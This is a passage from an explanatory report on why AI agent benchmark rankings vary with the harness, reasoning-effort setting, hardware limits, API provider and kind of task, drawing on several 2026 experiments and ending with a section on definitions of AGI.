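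Adding more tests to an index won't necessarily average out harness effects. They cancel only if they favour different models on different tests, and an index may use the same harness for more than one test. Artificial Analysis runs both Terminal-Bench tests, which together make up a quarter of the Intelligence Index, in mini-swe-agent. If that harness lowered a model's score by four percentage points on each, the model would lose one index point, which was the gap between the top two models in October.

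## Separating the model's share from the harness's share: experiments of 2026

Most harness comparisons so far also changed something else, such as the time limit, or covered only a few pairings. A crossed design, in which researchers run every model in every harness on the same tasks, removes much of this ambiguity. The results form a table with one row per model and one column per harness.

Several teams published crossed or partly crossed experiments in 2026. One team put the range of model effects at 5.2 times the range of harness effects, while another found that harnesses explain more of the variation than models do. Both results can be right because the teams tested different ranges of models, used different benchmarks and did not all measure the same thing.

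### Splitting a table of scores

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks of office, research and software work. Two of the models and two of the harnesses make a small example:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 68.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 60.0 | 69.5 | 64.8 |
| Average | 64.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |

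The model effect is a model's average minus the overall average, which gives +1.5 for Terra and −1.5 for Kimi. The harness effect, calculated the same way from the columns, is −2.0 for Claude Code and +2.0 for OpenCode. If only these two effects mattered, Terra in Claude Code would score 66.3 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 65.8. It scored 68.5. The extra 2.7 points are the interaction, which is the part of a score that depends on the pairing. In a two-by-two table, the interaction is the same size in every cell. Here it is +2.7 for Terra in Claude Code and Kimi in OpenCode, and −2.7 for the other two pairings.

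In general,

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun noise,

where the last term is the difference between repeated runs of the same pairing.

The harness effect cancels out when two models run in the same harness. Terra's lead is 2 × (1.5 + 2.7), or about 8.5 points, in Claude Code and 2 × (1.5 − 2.7), or −2.4 points, in OpenCode. In a two-by-two comparison, the models' ranking reverses between harnesses whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect, whatever the size of the harness effect.

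Yao and colleagues ran each pairing only once. They give 95% intervals of roughly ±3.5 points for two similar comparisons, so Terra's lead in Claude Code is probably real, but Kimi's lead in OpenCode could be due to chance.

Another reversal held up when the researchers repeated the runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested models on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number of tasks solved in each of two runs:

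| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

Both models average 23.75 tasks over the four runs, so the model effect is zero and which model looks better depends only on the harness. But this pair stands out among 21 possible pairs, and the runs used the same 45 tasks, so new tasks would probably show a smaller reversal. On 445 other tasks from the same benchmark, DeepSeek scored less than two points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 14 points higher on the original 45.

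### How large a gap has to be

Repeating a run with nothing changed shows how much of a gap could be noise. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode and repeated many of the runs. They then counted flips, meaning tasks that a model solved in one run but not in the other. On the 45 hard tasks, the median results were:

| What changed between the two runs | Tasks that flipped |
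|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Changing the harness thus altered about as many outcomes as doing nothing. Most flips cancel out, because some tasks go from failure to success and others the opposite way. When two pass rates are close, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

standard error ≈ √(f / n),

where f is the share of tasks that flip and n is the number of tasks. A gap needs to be about two standard errors wide before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

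| Number of tasks | Gap needed if 13% flip | Gap needed if 26% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 445 | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |

These thresholds are rough, because Liu and Han's own test is stricter on small task sets and fewer tasks flip on easier sets (6 to 8% in reruns of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks). A single comparison will miss a true difference exactly as large as the threshold about half the time. Liu and Han estimate that a difference has to be about 5 points on 445 tasks to be detected four times out of five. Detecting a half-point lead that reliably, such as Gemini 4 Neon's over Carbon in legal research, would take about 20,000 tasks even at the lower flip rate.

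One of their results shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han also cite an earlier experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points.

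By this standard, most of the measured harness differences were small. Four models also ran on the larger set, which gives twelve pairwise comparisons of harnesses. In eight of them, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code offers many tools and mini-SWE-agent only a command line. Claude Opus 5.5 did not clearly benefit from Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. It solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

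The largest exception on the 445 tasks was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model that scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. The drop occurred because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. Thirty-four of the model's attempts in OpenCode ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, though not significantly more than chance would. Models that write shorter responses would rarely hit the limit, so the same harness can hurt one model and not another.

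### The harness's share on medical tasks

To turn effects into shares of the total variation, researchers square each effect and divide by the sum of the squares. In the example with Terra and Kimi, the squares are 2.3 for the model, 4.0 for the harness and 7.5 for the interaction, or 17%, 29% and 54% of the total. With more models and harnesses, researchers add up the squared effects over all runs. If they also repeat each pairing, they can separate the interaction from rerun noise.

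Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five open-weight models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks. They ran every pairing three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. They served all the models on the same local system with the same one-hour limit, but left most of each harness's own settings alone. Averaged over four kinds of task, the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share |
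|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Harness | 12% |
| Interaction | 12% |
| Rerun noise | 18% |

The harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter of the variation overall, but the shares differed by task. When models had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and interaction accounted for 40%. In clinical data work, such as screening patients for trials, models rarely succeeded, and rerun noise accounted for more of the variation (40%) than the model did (36%).

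No harness was best for every model. On clinical calculations, the Hermes harness gave the best results for three models, Claude Code for one and Codex for one. These leads were mostly tiny. The best harness was clearly ahead of the second-best in only two of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task, both times when Claude Code ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Much of the harness effect came from whether the model gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared scores on calculations and patient histories using only the questions that a model had answered in all five harnesses. In eight of ten cases, the scores differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation attempts in the ZeroClaw harness but usually produced an answer in Codex and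 Claude Code. A model can therefore score low because it runs out of time in a particular harness, even if it is capable of finding the answer.

Wang and colleagues also built their own harness with features they could switch off one at a time. Removing the displayed plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks from 18% to zero, and the model ended its attempts much sooner. Qwen's score stayed at 44%. Removing the summaries of older text hurt both models' performance on these tasks, because the full record soon exceeded the space available. Any model all but needs such summaries on a long task, so their benefit is mainly a harness effect. The plan helped only one of the two models, so its benefit is an interaction between model and harness.

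### Wide fields and close races

The most widely quoted comparison comes from Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, and estimated an effect for each model and each harness while allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

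The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 down to GPT-5 nano, a very cheap model. Including weak models widens the range of model effects. A similarly poor harness would have widened the range of harness effects, but all four harnesses were established ones.

The design was also only partly crossed. Every model ran in two harnesses, the shared Terminus-2 and its developer's own: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's. No model ran in another developer's harness, so if OpenAI's models do well in Codex, this design cannot show whether Codex is a good harness in general or suits OpenAI's models in particular.

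The harness made more difference among stronger models in a follow-up test. Shi and colleagues selected 82 hard tasks, called them Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on them, eight of which had not been in the first experiment:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Developer's own harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 19.5% | 28.0% | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 15.9% | 20.7% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11.0% | 13.4% | 2.4 |

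The order is the same in both harnesses, but comparing scores across harnesses could have reversed it, since GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or web search, which probably explains part of the gains. The other six models ran in Claude Code as their second harness, and none scored more than about a point higher there than in Terminus-2.

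Harness-Bench shows how strongly the result depends on which models take part. Yao and colleagues published each model's average score and its spread across the seven harnesses, which is enough to work out the shares for different selections of models:

| Models included | Model's share | Harness, interaction and rerun noise |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 49% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 29% |
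| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 69% |

Qwen's score varied unusually widely between harnesses, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode, while the other models' scores differed by only 5.0 to 9.5 points. In Goose, Qwen repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that the harness did not have, whereas other models used the command line. With Qwen excluded, most of the remaining difference between models came from Gemma, which averaged about ten points below the rest. The other eight models averaged between 65.8 and 70.7, and the choice among them affected scores less than all other factors combined.

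The result of the medical experiment also depends on which models are included. For each kind of task, Wang and colleagues divided the variation in scores from changing the harness by the variation from changing the model. On patient histories, this ratio was 0.64 with all five models, so the model mattered more. With only the study's three main models, it was 1.45, so the harness mattered more.

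Shi and colleagues' ratio of 5.2 is therefore useful for choosing between a leading model and a very cheap one, but much less so for comparing models at the top of a ranking, where several are similar in strength and a few points determine the order.

### Choosing a harness for each model

If interactions between models and harnesses matter, choosing a separate harness for each model should raise scores. In Harness-Bench, six of the seven harnesses were best for at least one model. All three GPT-5.6 models scored higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex.

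Picking each model's highest score after the fact would partly reward luck, so Yao and colleagues chose harnesses on one set of tasks and measured the benefit on others. They compared using the best single harness for all models with choosing one for each model, and repeated the procedure with 20 ways of dividing the tasks.

The average score changed by at most 0.14 points in either direction, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, from a base of about 26% across all pairings. A task in Harness-Bench has several parts, and a model can get partial credit for some of them. The harness apparently has more effect on whether a model finishes the last part than on how much of the work it does. The clearest example is GLM-5.3, which scored 68.6 in Codex and 70.3 in OpenCode but completed 22% of tasks in full in Codex and 36% in OpenCode.

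The gains would probably be larger for work that involves images. On 26 such tasks, Terra led Kimi by 42 points in Codex and trailed it by 22 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. With so few tasks and one run of each, the exact margins are unreliable, but the difference between harnesses is far larger than on text tasks.

### Score or value for money

*Just a Wrapper?*, an August 2026 analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, found instead that harnesses explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. It used results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one harness and reports both accuracy and cost.

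They first predicted a model's accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost, with accuracy on the ln(s / (1 − s)) scale from the ECI formula. This explained about 52% of the variation. They then added either a separate effect for each model or one for each harness, and the harness effects improved the prediction more.

This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' result because the two analyses answer different questions. Suppose one model scores 40% for a dollar and another scores 60% for ten dollars. A comparison of scores alone attributes the full 20-point gap to the stronger model. If a tenfold increase in spending usually raises accuracy by 20 points, Gundlach and colleagues' method attributes the whole gap to cost and none of it to the model. The model effects then include only accuracy beyond what is usual for the cost. The method also credits a harness for the saving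 when it reaches the same accuracy with fewer tokens.

The data are also limited because most harnesses on the leaderboard ran on only one benchmark, often one their makers had designed them for. Gundlach and colleagues compare them mainly with a single general-purpose harness, so a different baseline could change the result.

Changing the harness can affect cost far more than accuracy. In the most extreme cases, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised harness reached the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost. Liu and Han found smaller differences that depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 cost only 8% more in the most expensive harness than in the cheapest, while GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much. GLM's cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved.

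Token use depends on the length of the instructions that a harness sends with every step, the amount of past text it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions come to 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent, the harness with the shortest instructions, used the most tokens because DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps on average in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step sent the growing record again.

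Higher spending did not reliably improve results in Harness-Bench either. GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much per task in the Nanobot harness as in OpenClaw, but it completed fewer tasks in full (25% versus 31%).

### When the harness does the model's work

A harness can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model collects trade records from a simulated server that sometimes fails or sends duplicates. In the original harness, ordinary software retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. A Kimi model and a Claude model both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

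The grading was faulty too. It checked the format of the submission and the model's own report, but not whether the records were correct, so a set of invented records got the same score as the right ones.

The researchers tested seven models with every combination of the old and new harness and the old and new grader. The new harness required the models to make the decisions themselves, and the new grader compared their records with the correct ones. With the old harness, all seven models tied under both graders. With the new harness and the old grader, the models behaved differently, but their scores did not reflect how many records they got right. Only the new harness and new grader together produced a meaningful ranking. With both, scores for eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models.

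A crossed experiment that used only harnesses like the old one would have found no model effect. The model's share therefore depends on which models are tested and how much of the work the harnesses leave to them. The problem extends beyond one small benchmark. On τ-bench, a customer-service test with sound grading, the researchers found that four harnesses shifted one model's score by up to 27 percentage points and changed the models' ranking.

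### Do different harnesses rank models alike?

Average effects can look small while rankings still change. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, therefore measured how well different harnesses agree on the order of models. They used nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. Many pairings were missing, so they fitted a statistical model to estimate each source of variation. With many tasks, their measure of agreement is approximately

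agreement = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)),

where V is the variance due to each source. A value of 1 means that all harnesses rank the models identically. The harness effect does not appear in the formula, because it raises or lowers all models together.

The lowest and highest of the nine results were far apart:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineMind2Web | Using websites | 0.151 | 0.004 to 0.577 |
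| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing scientific results | 0.852 | 0.631 to 0.947 |

The intervals are wide because the leaderboard had only two harnesses for OnlineMind2Web and three for CORE-Bench Hard. But they do not overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is probably real. On OnlineMind2Web, the ranking in one harness may poorly predict the ranking in another.

Two harnesses can produce similar rankings across a wide range of models, where a leading model easily beats a weak one, and still order models from the same family differently. On CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues found that the order of models in the benchmark's own harness was negatively correlated with their order in Claude Code. That comparison covers only Claude models, whereas Hardy and colleagues' estimate uses all 34 model settings with results on the benchmark.

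More tasks do little to solve this problem. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / h),

where h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, one harness gives a reliability of at most 0.5, even with unlimited tasks, while four harnesses allow 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On OnlineMind2Web it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

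Rankings of complete systems (specific pairings of model and harness) from the same data have a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone. A company that plans to use exactly the pairing tested can therefore rely on the system ranking, but that ranking would be a poor guide to the same models in another harness.

Hardy and colleagues' results also support combining benchmarks. For a ranking meant to cover many kinds of agentic work, they estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on any one benchmark would count for less. But if one harness gives a model an advantage on every benchmark, testers can reduce that advantage only by using more harnesses.

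## Effort settings, hardware and API providers

Even in a fixed harness, a model's name does not fully describe what testers ran. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of questions about professional spreadsheets, therefore ranks "configurations", each a model plus its reasoning setting. The setting can matter more than the choice of model. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index launched, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on max effort and 35 on low.

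That 23-point spread is almost twice Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro and more than seven times its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored one point below a much smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at max effort. Users pay for every token a model writes, so the extra reasoning raised Opus 5.5's cost per task from $0.98 at low effort to $10.04 at max.

Comparing all models at the same setting would not solve the problem, because the same name can mean different things for different models. "High" is the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon but the second-highest for Gemini 4 Neon, and OpenAI and Anthropic call their top setting "max".

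### When more effort does not help

Neon took third place on the index at xhigh, its top effort setting, but leads GDP.pdf at a lower one. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* ranks it first at high effort, with 33.4%, and lists it at 32.8% at medium. It scored 28.0% at xhigh. GPT-6 Astra's leading CritPt result also came at high effort rather than max.

Chance could explain Neon's drop. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 100 GDP.pdf tasks five times, so 33.4% is 167 successes in 500 attempts and 28.0% is 140. If all attempts were independent, the gap of 5.4 points would have a standard error of

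√(0.334 × 0.666 / 500 + 0.280 × 0.720 / 500) ≈ 2.9 points.

The gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The true standard error on these 100 tasks is probably smaller, since some tasks are easy for Neon and others nearly impossible, and repeated attempts at such tasks mostly end the same way. But with many models, tests and settings to compare, a few drops of this size would occur by chance.

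The result at medium makes it less likely that the drop from high to xhigh is due to a single lucky run at high. Still, if all three settings were equally good and the attempts were independent, differences this large would occur about 13% of the time. The drop is therefore uncertain, but a large gain from xhigh is unlikely, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 0.3.

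More reasoning might also really hurt performance, for two possible reasons. First, the grading criteria in *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) cover claims an answer must not make as well as facts it must contain. In an example published by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of eleven criteria for a question about a genetic disorder but failed because it listed one condition as a separate subtype. A model that reasons for longer may find more to add, and one unwanted addition is enough to fail. Second, Neon had no tools on this test, so it could not use the extra effort to check its work by running code. Comparing its answers at the two settings would show whether either explanation is right.

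The rules for failed attempts can also affect slow settings. Artificial Analysis counts errors and missing attempts on GDP.pdf as zero. In GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues leave out attempts that exceed the one-hour limit, so frequent timeouts don't directly lower a setting's score.

The 5.4-point drop on GDP.pdf lowers Neon's index total by only about 0.3 points because the test has a weight of 5%. The drop matters more to someone choosing a model for document work. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard* lists most models only at their top setting, so a better result at a lower setting would not appear.

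### Memory and processor limits

Rankings often list the effort setting but rarely describe the computer an agent worked on, which can also affect its score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computer cluster. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks.

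Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. A tester can treat this amount as a guaranteed minimum, a hard maximum or both. Anthropic's cluster enforced it as both, so it shut down a task's container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) whenever memory use exceeded the limit, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system tolerated short spikes.

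Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The main results were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

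The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the limit had no effect.

Up to 3x, the extra resources prevented crashes but barely raised the score, because most attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the model must have been solving tasks it could not solve before. With more memory, it could install large software packages or run demanding test programs.

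A task that involves fitting a statistical network to data shows how a memory limit could change a ranking. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. This works under a generous limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory and is possible under either limit.

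The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Scores moved in the same direction for other Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other developers. The study shows that limits change scores, but not how often they change how rival models rank.

Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps of less than 3 percentage points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. This rule is sensible for comparing scores from different testers. Within one tester's ranking, where all models get the same resources, chance is usually the bigger concern, although a shared limit can still suit one model's approach better than another's. Anthropic also recommends that benchmarks specify guaranteed and maximum resources separately, and found that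 a maximum of 3x worked well for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on the model's servers, but did not measure this.

### Prompts, sampling and providers

In a post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI traces further differences to how testers prompt and access the model. Even GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 multiple-choice questions, has no standard prompt. Epoch AI compared four widely used testing programs and found that each used a different set-up. One asks the model to think step by step, while another asks only for the letter of the answer.

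The programs also use different default temperatures, ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at 0 it should always choose the most likely one. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same set-up varied by a similar amount.

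Setting the temperature to 0 does not make agentic scores repeatable either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that scores on SWE-bench Verified still had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs.

How testers connect to a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. They usually use an API, an interface that lets their software send the model requests over the internet. Many companies support a common format called Chat Completions, so testers can easily run the same program on many models. But the model maker MiniMax reported a score 23 points higher on τ-bench, the customer-service test, with its own API format than with the common one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. One possible reason is that some formats do not return a model's earlier reasoning to it on the next turn.

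Open-weight models add another complication, because many companies can run the same model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested several of these models through different providers and found differences in score for all of them. The causes included:

- Some providers rejected requests when traffic was high, or returned empty or incomplete answers.
- Some cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond properly, and several providers did not allow that many.
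- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the effort setting when Epoch AI reached it through the intermediary OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high.

In the last case, a ranking could have listed three effort settings although the model had run at only one.

Epoch AI's experiment overstates how much these problems distort published rankings. It counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, whereas Epoch AI normally makes sure no such failures remain in its published scores. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times and does not publish results affected by persistent failures. However, retries cannot help when a provider cuts every long answer short.

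Later measurements suggest that the problem depends on the model. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing providers with its own copy of each model, run from the official weights. On a set of hard academic questions, the providers of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with the tightest output limits scored at most half as much as this reference copy. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool use, compared with 37% for the reference. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

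Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* combines three tests into one figure per provider:

provider accuracy = 100% × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 3,

where each r is the provider's score on a test divided by the reference score. A provider that scored 22% instead of 37% on tool use and matched the reference on the other two tests would get about 86%. That sounds like a minor loss, but someone who needs the model to use tools would lose about 40% of its successes.

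Providers can also lower a model's scores through deliberate choices, such as storing its parameters with less precision to make it faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that provider faults affected newer models more than established ones, probably because providers need time to fix bugs. A ranking published in a model's first week could therefore understate its ability. The developer's own API would be the natural reference, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data-security guarantees, so testers are reluctant to send it private questions.

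### Best setting or equal cost

Once testers have dealt with hardware and providers, they still have to choose an effort setting. A headline ranking usually takes each model's best result, whatever it costs. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol in November, by 59 to 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol cost about 15% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, or roughly $0.94. For about the same money, Opus 5.5 can run only at low effort:

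| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 57 | about $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Opus 5.5 leads by 2 points at the best settings, but Sol leads by 22 points at a budget of one dollar per task. The costs and the low-effort score for Opus 5.5 date from October, when its best score was 58. That score has since been revised slightly, but the change is too small to affect the result.

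The case for using the best setting is that it comes closest to showing what a model can do. A model's failure at a cheap setting doesn't show that AI can't solve a research problem or carry out a dangerous cyberattack. Cost also matters little when a correct answer is worth thousands of dollars.

But a ranking by best setting lets developers gain points by adding a more expensive setting. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at high effort, its default setting, matched Gemini 4 Carbon's score for less than half of Carbon's $7.76 per task. At xhigh, Neon scored one point more than Carbon and cost $6.44 per task. Moving from high to xhigh added more than $2.56 per task for that one point, which users who keep the default setting don't get.

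Ranking models at equal cost is fairer to a buyer with a fixed budget and thousands of routine tasks, and it gives credit for efficiency. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on the index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost about 40% as much per task.

However, a ranking at equal cost can change even if the models stay the same. Carbon was half price until 30 November, which would have cut its cost per task to about $3.90, well below Neon's at xhigh. When the discount ended, Carbon became the more expensive of the two. Costs also depend on the choice of tests. Under version 5, Astra's cost per task at max effort rose to $6.24, from $3.26 in September, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rose to $1.27, from the $0.72 reported in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026).

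Ranking models at equal cost also requires choosing a budget, and that choice can change which model wins. Artificial Analysis avoids choosing one by plotting score against cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without being worse on the other. On 17 November, OpenAI's models made up most of this frontier, and Anthropic's and Meta's made up the rest. Carbon was not on it, although only two models had a higher best score.

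## Uneven ability across kinds of task: a definition of AGI and OpenAI's research tasks

Even when testers hold the harness, effort setting and hardware constant, a model can do one kind of work much better than another. The word "jagged" for this unevenness comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Since then, researchers have compared models with people across ten mental abilities, and OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish different kinds of research work.

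### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants did tasks similar to their normal work. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half the consultants did 18 small tasks that GPT-4 could handle well, such as proposing a new kind of shoe and planning how to market it. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet for this case seemed to point to one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. The researchers had chosen the case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

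On the 18 tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. On the business case, about 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find it.

The "frontier" in the title is the boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do. It is jagged because it doesn't follow human ideas of difficulty, so two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides. The experiment showed that such tasks exist and that skilled people don't always notice them, but not how common they are, since the researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would fail. It also measured people working with a model, not the model alone. GPT-4 is long outdated, and a current model might well solve the case.

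### Ten abilities at 10% each

Describing a model's unevenness more fully requires a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that has at least the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from studies of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

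One standard list has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts about science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
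| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining newly learned information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
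| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total, but its scores ranged from full marks in mathematics to zero for storing long-term memories. It scored zero there because a language model's parameters do not change while people use it, so it retains nothing between conversations unless other software saves the information and supplies it again.

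These results are from 2025. Current models would probably score higher in at least some domains, such as vision, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still used the 2025 scores. GPT-5 ran in "Auto" mode, in which the system decides how much to reason, so a fixed high setting might have given a different profile of scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for breadth. Psychologists had settled on the broad abilities before anyone tested GPT-5, so a developer cannot reach 100 by choosing the domains in which its model does well. Google had far more freedom when it chose which results to publish for Gemini 4 Neon. But the paper points out that AI researchers later decided how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them. The definition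 also leaves unclear whether a system only has to perform well when prompted.

### When an average hides a missing ability

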